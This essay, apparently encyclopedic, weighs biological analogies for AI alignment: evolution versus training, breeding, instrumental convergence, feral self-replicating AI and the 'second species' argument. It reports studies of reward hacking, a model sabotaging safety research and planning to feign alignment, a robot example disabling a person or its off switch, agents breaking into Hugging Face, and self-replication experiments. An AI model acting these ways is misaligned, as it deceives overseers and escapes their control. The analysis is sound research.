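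AI developers, by contrast, can keep their criterion fixed. For example, they can reward a classifier for labelling pictures correctly throughout training. The essay's alternative title therefore claims that evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalisation of alignment.

Defenders reply that one could describe all of this as selection for a single conditional strategy, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". Animals do evolve such strategies. A complete strategy for maximising fitness everywhere would be enormously complicated, and brains that could work it out would have used more energy than the benefits justified, so organisms evolved simpler approximations. A network with limited capacity could also end up with approximations.

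I think the objection corrects the first premise but does not remove the worry. Gradient descent has no goals either, so evolution does not differ from it in this respect. The contrast between shifting selection in evolution and constant selection in training is also smaller than it looks, because developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to earn good ratings from people or other models, and then to pass automatic tests. These criteria can conflict, for example when a flattering answer gets a better rating than an accurate one.

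### Did humans diverge from it?

Critics of the second premise point out that most people want children and care about their relatives, and that humans have become extremely numerous. Measured by population, human drives have served human genes very well. But people still do much less to spread their genes than they could. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to little more than two, mostly because people chose to have fewer children. A man who cared only about passing on his genes would donate to as many sperm banks as possible, but few men want to do this. Humans are better described as partly aligned with fitness than as wholly misaligned.

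A more serious objection is that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, a theory Hamilton published in 1964, and selection cannot strengthen a desire for something that no individual can represent. It could strengthen hunger, lust and affection for children, which already existed and increased fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns from text about human welfare, honesty and its developers' intentions before anyone trains it to act on them. Training could then attach its behaviour to these concepts instead of to crude substitutes.

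A model's understanding of what its developers want is a critical disanalogy for anyone who infers from evolution that training can only instil crude substitutes for the intended goal. This understanding makes it possible for training to pick the right concept, but does not establish that it will. The model may also have concepts of what its graders like and of how to pass a test, and these can produce the same scores as the right concept.

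Pope also objects to the usual description of the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, because no individual went from one to the other. A modern child's brain is newly initialised and learns from different experiences than an ancestral child's did. Someone who likes ice cream, for example, has eaten it and found it rewarding. In Pope's terms, the comparison is between two training runs on different data, so it cannot show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

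He is right about individuals, and this weakens the parallel with a model whose weights stay fixed after training. But if values depend so heavily on details of experience, developers face a related problem whenever they train a new model with new data and methods. Evolution also made sweetness rewarding long before ice cream existed. That reward worked when sweet foods were fruit and honey, but it produced different results once people could easily buy sweets.

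### What one case can show

Much of the dispute arises because people draw two different conclusions from evolution. The weaker is that a search process can produce a system whose goals differ from what the process selected for. Defenders of the analogy say this is all they need from evolution, and one case is enough to prove it. The stronger conclusion is that such goals usually differ greatly from what was selected for, which one case cannot establish.

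Pope mainly argues against a version of the stronger conclusion, that an AI system's alignment would fail during a sharp left turn. To repeat the human case, he argues, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose rewards made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares drawing lessons from the human case to learning about car safety from a company that used landmines as hubcaps. He also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs.

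One published reply is that Pope's conditions are too strict. To escape the outer process's control, an inner learner only has to be better at whatever matters, and need not be deliberate or billions of times stronger. The 88 pairs are encouraging, but they all come from systems of broadly similar ability, and the dispute is about far more capable ones.

The same critic asks what people would have concluded if humans had turned out to be devoted to maximising their fitness. They would surely have counted it as good news for AI, so the actual outcome must be at least slightly bad news. This is correct as a point about probability, but the news may be very slight. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training processes in general instil the intended goal or fail to. Suppose also that evolution would produce humans who ignore fitness with a probability of 95 per cent if such processes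 usually fail, and of 60 per cent even if they usually succeed, because of its poor feedback and its lack of a designer. Observing actual humans then raises the probability of usual failure from 50 per cent to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent.

The more we explain the human outcome by features unique to evolution, the closer the two percentages become and the less we learn from that outcome.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that critics misunderstand the role of evolution in the book, where it supports only the claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The alarming conclusion needs further premises, especially that some complications appear only when a system can reflect on its aims, invent technology or build other systems. Technology gave humans many new ways to satisfy old desires, and an AI system that no longer needed human approval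 would also have options it lacked as an assistant. Developers could not realistically test in advance how it would then behave, just as pretending to make someone emperor of the galaxy would not show how they would act if they really were. The argument depends mostly on these further premises, and human evolution provides only limited support for them.

### Two closer comparisons

People who accept the objections to natural selection often propose selective breeding or a single lifetime of learning as a better model of training.

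| Process | What it changes | Who or what determines success | Typical feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Surroundings and other organisms | Surviving offspring |
| Selective breeding | Genomes | A breeder | The breeder's choice of parents |
| Learning in one lifetime | Synapses | Innate rewards and experience | Frequent rewards and errors in prediction |
| Training a network | Weights | Developers' data and scoring | A slope for every weight |

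Breeders use a special case of Lande's equation, R = h²S. R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next, h² is the proportion of variation in the trait that offspring inherit from their parents, and S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's. If dogs average 50 on a scale of friendliness, the chosen parents average 60 and h² is 0.3, the next generation should average 53. The mathematics is the same as in nature, but a person decides what counts as success and can change the test when dogs pass it for the wrong reason.

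Dogs make the comparison between AI training and animal breeding fairly reassuring. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing human faces triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked. Christiano thinks breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is, and that it leads to a more tentative conclusion. If people had been bred for friendliness and obedience, he expects they would be friendly and obedient across the current range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these people carefully managed the breeding, he thinks it might fail only at abilities far beyond today's.

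But breeders have never tested their results on animals that could outwit them. A vastly intelligent dog might love its owner and still prefer to replace him with someone who threw the ball all day. Breeding therefore supports confidence about behaviour under conditions like those in which the breeder selected, and much less about behaviour after a large gain in power. (Domestication also has side effects, and AI systems undergo further selection once companies release them, but these are separate from how training forms goals.)

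Learning within a lifetime works more like training than evolution does. Brains and neural networks both learn through frequent small changes to connections, partly by predicting what comes next and partly from reward. The innate reward system corresponds to the developers' scoring, and adult values correspond to what the model learns. Most children acquire many of the values of the people who raise them, so this analogy suggests a much better outcome than the history of contraception does. Developers also have more control over rewards than parents, because they can choose not to reward a model for bullying or cheating, which children may enjoy whatever their parents think.

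Byrnes nevertheless cautions that even a careful designer of rewards may fail to anticipate what a learner will come to value, particularly once it can invent things. He imagines a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago and gave them sensible innate rewards for food, safety and exploration. She would have been surprised by astrology, video games and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. In the comparison with learning over a lifetime, goals depend on chosen rewards and experiences rather than on a blind search. Developers therefore have more control, but they can still make mistakes.

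### Experiments on learned goals

Researchers can now study how training shapes goals in AI systems themselves. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They had played the training levels well but had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Unlike natural selection, the researchers could change the training levels to correct this, and the behavior became much less common when they placed the coin at random in a small share of them.

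Language models show a related failure, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks where it could usually see how the scoring worked. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1 per cent). In one research task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no every time. Unlike ancestral humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, o3 could recognise that reward hacking went against what the user intended, but it sometimes did it anyway.

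Other experiments test whether training on a narrow task changes behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

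Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and signal success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and other misbehaviour increased at about the same time, although the training had not rewarded it. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, the model tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Standard safety training on conversations then made the model behave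 well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it used tools.

When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and most of the rewarded behaviour stayed the same, but the apparent meaning of cheating changed. Similarly, a child can learn to bluff at cards without becoming dishonest.

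The percentages in these studies are weak evidence of how often released models have hidden aims. Betley and colleagues chose questions that brought out the effect, and MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model the tricks and selected tasks where those tricks would work. But both teams compared models that differed in known ways, which nobody can do with human evolution.

These experiments show directly that training on one objective can produce behaviour aimed at another, so this weaker conclusion no longer needs the analogy with evolution. The analogy also could not have predicted some of the results. Nothing about how our desires for sweetness and sex evolved suggests that one sentence of instruction could determine whether a model's bad habit spreads. Learning within a lifetime fits the results better, because the model seems to draw on what it has read about the kind of person who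 cheats.

The analogy is harder to replace for systems that could act without human permission, because researchers cannot safely test a model by giving it that freedom. They can simulate it, but a capable model may recognise the simulation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the email test. Human evolution is a real example of an intelligent species gaining enormous new freedom and using it for ends that selection had never directly favoured. But it is only one example, from a process with no designer and much poorer feedback than training, and it should be given less weight the more closely researchers can study a future system's training.

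## Natural selection and domestication of AI systems

AI systems could acquire dangerous motives through training, and natural selection may be another route. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems will have no urge to dominate people, because evolution produced that urge and AI did not evolve. They trace the fear of an AI takeover to a confusion between intelligence and the drive for power. Intelligence and that drive went together in the primates from which humans evolved, because cleverness helped individuals gain rank and leave more offspring. But intelligence by itself, they write, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

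Zador and LeCun infer from other intelligent animals that dominance depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. These examples partly support their argument and are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. However, an AI system without that drive could still seek power as a means to another goal. It could also acquire the drive later if AI systems began to evolve.

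### Power as a means to an end

The argument from instrumental convergence, that power helps with almost any goal, does not depend on an evolved drive. When LeCun posted the article online, Stuart Russell replied with a simple mathematical example, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. In the example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person.

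Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the person intervenes is 1 per cent. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan, even though the robot has no survival instinct or wish for power.

Zador replied that people might retaliate, and LeCun that any sensible designer would build in safeguards. Some invented numbers show how these replies change the robot's expected reward:

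| Situation | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Block the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's example | 0.99 | 1 | – |
| People stop the robot 5% of the time if it attacks | 0.99 | 0.95 | – |
| The robot loses 100 points for harming anyone | 0.99 | −99 | – |
| The same penalty, but the robot can also block its off switch | 0.99 | −99 | 1 |

Both replies have limits. The risk of retaliation protects people only while they are strong enough to retaliate, and a penalty covers only the harms its designer thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

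LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of errands, but a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market never finishes. LeCun thought designers could correct a bad objective when problems appeared, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the same case supported his own side, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook could at least change the objective without resistance from the system.

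The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the two sides mainly disagreed about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not.

TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that nobody asked how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, or how likely an AI system is to learn to seek it. A simple count illustrates the first probability. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves three others open, and a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to favour any of the four. Staying on is then the best plan for 75 per cent of goals. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the figure is 99 per cent. However, developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to shut down when asked. The count is therefore a reason to expect trouble from goals that nobody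 has shaped carefully, but it is weak evidence about the goals of a particular system.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no real system could evaluate the enormous number of possible outcomes. This rules out a perfect planner, but a system can pursue generally useful resources without being one. People cannot evaluate every outcome either, and they still save money before they know what they will spend it on.

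A recent incident fits Russell's argument better than the idea of an evolved drive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly as a means of finding out how the test's scorer worked. The incident is weaker evidence about self-preservation, and the test already called for hacking. Still, it shows that an AI's lack of an animal's appetite for power protects people less than Zador and LeCun suggested.

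### AI systems as an evolving population

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks questioned their other premise, that AI does not evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

- **Variation:** there are many AI systems, and they differ.
- **Differences in success:** some systems spread more widely than others.
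- **Inheritance:** developers copy features of existing systems into later ones.

Hendrycks expects natural selection to produce selfish AI systems, because organisms that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives. A person and an AI system have a relatedness of zero, so under Hamilton's rule, kin selection would never favour one making a sacrifice for the other. Two copies of the same model would have a relatedness of 1. If the rule applied to them, selection could favour close cooperation between copies, which might make them more dangerous to people.

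Altruism can also evolve through reciprocity, when helping others brings help in return. Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity would protect people once AI systems surpassed them at everything. However, Lo and Zhao's model describes conditions in which help from humans could still favour helpful AI.

He thinks competition will drive the process. Companies and governments will hand more decisions to AI because their rivals do, and they will adopt the most effective agents, even deceptive ones that seek power. AI generations could also follow each other much faster than generations of viruses, which would leave people little time to respond.

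Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when selection is blind. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and most dogs are not selfish or domineering. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

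They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A process can be close to the typical case of natural selection in one respect and far from it in another:

| Dimension | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Largely changes that developers choose |
| Size of changes | Small genetic steps | Sometimes complete redesigns |
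| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | By the surroundings, without foresight | By developers, customers and regulators |
| Control of reproduction | The organism | Developers |

Some living things also depart from the typical case. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and slime moulds have no clear divide between generations. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they do not evolve.

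A less Darwinian process is not always safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI systems that borrow useful code with bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance from other species, since both can gain a trait without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing and large redesigns make AI development less like ordinary evolution, but they could help a harmful trait to spread. The reassuring part of Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on who selects AI systems and who controls their reproduction (the last two rows of the table).

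### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet this test, but house cats only partly do, because most choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet it, because people decide which models to build and release. OpenAI's staff made those decisions for GPT-5, which did not arise through GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

Domestication spreads the traits that breeders want. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, so aggression is a disadvantage for most dogs. Breeders of fighting dogs, however, selected for aggression and produced aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. For example, an army could domesticate AI systems by selecting them for their ability to kill.

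Breeders can also get results they did not choose. Before modern genetics, they could select only for traits they could observe, and some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Developers face a similar problem with neural networks, which they only partly understand. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this but think it makes AI development resemble traditional breeding rather than blind evolution. They are right that ignorance of how the networks work does not by itself favour selfishness, but it makes selfishness harder to select against if something else causes it.

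The comparison with breeding is less straightforward in a market, where no single breeder is in charge. But competition can evidently select for safety when customers and the law reward it. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers wanted safe flights, and regulators set standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich describe a similar trend towards safety in nuclear power.

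However, plane crashes are widely reported, and passengers care because they could be on the next plane. A company that uses a deceptive AI agent might profit while somebody else is harmed, and the deception could remain hidden for years. Boudry and Friederich add that AI differs from these technologies in having so many uses that regulators cannot easily list the ways it could fail, and in behaving in ways that are harder to predict from its design. They reply that wide use also means many kinds of testing, each of which selects for what people want. But the tests do this only if they measure what people want.

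An AI system that understands how developers choose their models might also behave well only while the developers are watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them, so the deception cannot explain where those aims came from. For natural selection to explain them, selfishness would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this. But selfish aims could come from training or from reasoning about how to achieve another goal. Selection might then spread them even though it did not create them.

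Boudry and Friederich see a serious danger if AI systems "go feral", as animals do when they escape and breed without human control. Such systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. After many generations, they would probably protect themselves, seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich think this could happen by accident or because somebody deliberately set up such a contest.

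They also doubt that a very intelligent AI system would be subject to blind evolution, since it could design its own successors. This may be true of a single system, but if there were many, planning within each lineage would not stop selection between lineages. Companies plan carefully too, yet some go bankrupt and others survive because of practices that nobody adopted with survival in mind.

### Selection for usefulness

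If people control the selection, the traits of AI systems depend on what people select for. Heylighen argues that users reward them for being useful and agreeable, and that this makes the systems flattering and submissive rather than dominant.

Heylighen begins with how values evolved. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, or it dies. Animals evolved internal tests that eliminate harmful actions before they prove fatal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that could be poisonous. Language models did not evolve under this pressure. Staff and machinery keep a data centre running. Heylighen expects that if the electricity failed, a model would stop without trying to restore it.

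He thinks the main danger is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He cites cases in which chatbots confirmed people's delusions or encouraged them towards suicide. A chatbot can cause these harms without having a hidden plan or a desire for power.

There is better evidence that today's models are sycophantic than that they are disposed to dominate anyone, and training on people's ratings is an obvious source of the sycophancy. But a sycophantic model can still influence people. A chatbot that users find hard to give up will spread and may shape what they believe.

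Usefulness also means different things for different products. A chatbot earns approval by pleasing the person using it. A company that buys an agent to complete long tasks will prefer one that finds a way around obstacles, which may include safety rules. Selection for usefulness could then favour agents that ignore restrictions, even though nobody wanted them to be selfish.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

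In a 2026 paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the argument about selection. They wrote about *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which success depends on an open environment.

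Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that catastrophe is less likely when humans control AI as breeders control animals. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how in an ecosystem, by contrast, variants that take resources or evade restrictions do better. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could also pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The three researchers therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

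They ask for complete control because partial control can select for escape. Boudry describes the same mechanism in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). The pests and microbes that best survive human attempts to destroy them are the ones that reproduce, and smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

How much control is enough depends on how much a system gains by escaping it. Suppose systems with some unwanted trait would leave b copies for every one left by other systems, but people catch and remove a proportion d of them before they reproduce. The trait spreads if

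b × (1 − d) > 1.

If the trait gives a 20 per cent advantage, b is 1.2, and people can stop it from spreading by catching just over one in six of the systems that have it. If the trait lets a system make ten copies for every one that others make, people have to catch more than nine in ten. As long as developers decide what to copy, resisting control brings little or no advantage, and imperfect screening may be enough. A system that copies itself without permission could have a very large b. Screening can also become less effective over time, because the systems that remain are the ones it tends to miss.

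Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the three researchers overstated how close it was. They had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems had always been under human control.

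Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* by citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

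They also give more specific reasons for concern. Breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. AI systems could also gain influence over people through deception, which might help the systems reproduce. They say their Wuhan comparison meant only that people knew how new animal diseases could emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

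Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* also objects that precaution can do harm when people ignore what they lose by going without a technology. One of his examples is the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often. He still allows for special caution about risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible. The Rio principle refers to *cost-effective* measures, so it cannot settle the dispute without an estimate of costs.

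Boudry denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread, but a released model gets no such benefit from misleading a user. He is right about most conversations with a released model. During training, however, behaviour that fools the grader can earn a higher score, and gradient descent then strengthens that behaviour. A false statement can also harm people whether or not the system that produced it had anything to gain.

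The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that control of AI agents can fail, which is one of the conditions for a feral population. The agents escaped some of their restrictions, and one reader objected that the attack showed the boundary between domesticated and feral systems breaking down. But feral animals also breed without human control, and there is no sign that these agents produced a lineage that evolved.

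Boudry finds some reassurance in biology, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less deadly. There are exceptions, such as the chytrid fungus that has driven many amphibian species to extinction. His point also applies only to AI systems that need people as a parasite needs a host, because competitors have less reason to spare each other.

The two sides nevertheless agree on an important policy, as Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. This ban would do little harm compared with restricting AI in general, since few useful products need to reproduce without permission.

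Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can tell when a system has moved from one to the other. They propose that developers check for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or other components persist in later versions.
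3. Something changes those components, such as further training or self-modification.
4. Some variants do better than others, for example in benchmarks, in the market or at avoiding detection.
5. The system has access to the outside world, such as the internet or cloud computers.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, a system should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and tests should show that it can still be shut down in unfamiliar situations.

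The list is useful because ordinary products already have several of these properties. Companies routinely keep an agent's memory, improve its tools and replace versions that perform badly. The most important change would be for a system to do all of this without a person approving the next copy. However, most of the proposed conditions are prohibitions, and regulators would also need to estimate how often a system could evade its controls and how quickly it could then spread.

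### What self-replicating models can do

Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. These abilities matter for control, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they are not yet a result of evolution.

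Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested which conditions for evolution language models can meet:

| System | Makes copies | Passes on variation | Improves through selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies its own file | Yes | No, because the copies are exact | No |
| Very small models built to replicate | Yes | Yes | Yes, at narrow tasks |
| Larger model that teaches a new one | In part, with much of its knowledge lost | Not tested over several generations | Not tested |

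Like most computer viruses, a model that copies its own file produces exact copies. It could spread and do a great deal of damage, but natural selection cannot act on identical copies. Hendrycks's argument requires variation as well as copying, so evidence that models can copy themselves is not evidence that they are evolving selfish drives.

Hintze's smallest models did evolve. In one population, only 5.5 per cent of the original model's offspring were exact copies of it. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring had risen to 92 per cent. Another lineage learned to play a simple game perfectly in 107 steps of selection.

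Abilities that did not affect reproduction decayed. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions correctly at the start but only 84 of them after 300 generations. If AI systems reproduced outside human control, honesty and obedience might likewise disappear simply because they did not help the systems to spread, a danger that Hendrycks's emphasis on selfishness can obscure.

Selection can also stop evolution. Most mutations are harmful, so variants that copy themselves more accurately tend to do better. When Hintze let small models pass on their weights with random changes, most of the populations with the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve others lost the ability to mutate and stopped evolving, which is possible because software, unlike an organism's genes, can be copied perfectly.

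For larger models, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Hintze had a model with 600 million weights teach a new one, which kept about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that producing 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. This would deter an amateur, but with 100 cards it would take just over two weeks. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and copying a leading system would take far more computation.

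Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not currently on a path to Darwinian evolution. He is more concerned about very small models, which could evolve with few resources to exploit a security weakness. Such a program would resemble a computer worm more than a rival to humanity.

He did not test a large model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further. Training a copy this way would cost much less than training a new model from scratch, and the copy could inherit what its parent had learned, as Müller and colleagues fear. Such deliberate changes would be less Darwinian than random mutations, but they could still produce a feral population if the systems, rather than people, determined which copies survived.

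## Humans and gorillas: the argument from a more intelligent species

The best-known biological argument that people could lose power over AI is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

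The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable about a similar danger. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decide that an owl could help them build, care for their young and watch for the cat. They set off to find an owl's egg or an abandoned chick. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, objects that they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, and soon find this difficult without an owl to practise on.

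Bostrom's fable of the sparrows resembles AI development more closely than the history of gorillas does, because the sparrows choose to bring the owl into their nest. But Bostrom invented the story, so it is not evidence of what happens when a weaker party raises a stronger one.

### The second species argument

Richard Ngo presents a more general form of the argument, which he calls the *second species argument*, in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). He writes that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and that if they do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

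When Joseph Carlsmith has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI, he says that advanced AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this version of the argument "very far from airtight logic" in his essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). He had earlier described the comparison with chimpanzees as "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

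The short version leaves out most of its premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. AI systems will form something like a species.
2. They will be more intelligent than humans.
3. Intelligence decides which side controls the other.
4. They will not care enough about humans to leave them in control of their own future.
5. Therefore, humans will lose control of their future.

Ngo's own version replaces the premise about a species with the premise that AI systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals. He is least confident in this new premise. He is most confident that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. He is next most confident that such systems would gain control if they were autonomous and misaligned, and somewhat less confident that their goals would be misaligned by default.

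### What would count as one AI organism

A gorilla is easy to count. An AI system is harder, because at least four things could count as the organism:

- **A set of weights** is like a genome. Developers can copy it exactly, but it does nothing until a computer runs it.
- **A running copy** is more like an animal, because it receives information and acts. It may last only as long as one task.
- **A lineage of models** is like a breed. It can persist for years, but it has no means of acting as a whole.
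- **A company together with its models** has money, computers, staff and legal rights. It can act and persist, but people still run it.

The choice affects how powerful the "species" seems. A running copy that stops after an hour is unlikely to rule the world, but a company with millions of such copies could have great influence. Carlsmith counts companies as human agents because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. This description will fit a company less well as AI systems do more of its work.

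Biologists face the same problem of deciding what an individual is. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as a test, and calls the members of any population that meets them *Darwinian individuals*. Such individuals can exist inside one another. A honeybee colony passes the test because it produces daughter colonies, and the bees in the colony and the cells in each bee also pass. What benefits one level can harm another, as when a cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the animal it belongs to.

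Human societies do not meet Rainey's standard for an individual in the evolutionary sense, because they do not leave offspring societies as bee colonies do. AI devices also fail it, since they do not reproduce without help. Neither a running copy of an AI nor a company is therefore an individual in this sense yet. This does little to ease concerns about power, because one society can expand and replace another without reproducing. Rainey compares this process to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain.

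Rainey expects a different kind of individual to appear, made up of a person and an AI device. If every child received a device containing the algorithms that their parents' devices had learned, natural selection would act on the person and device together. He thinks this could happen soon and make people increasingly dependent on their devices, and he worries that governments or religious groups could manipulate what children inherit. If people and devices did merge in this way, it would be misleading to describe humans and AI as two separate species.

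He also describes an experiment that shows how selection can turn a mixed group into a unit. Researchers grew red and green strains of a bacterium together in small wells. The green strain grew faster and took over when the researchers chose at random which wells would supply the next generation. When they instead chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived through 35 rounds, because selection between groups outweighed the green strain's advantage within them. Developers who chose which teams of AI agents to keep by their joint results would create a similar pressure, and each agent's behaviour would come to depend on what helped its team.

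### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

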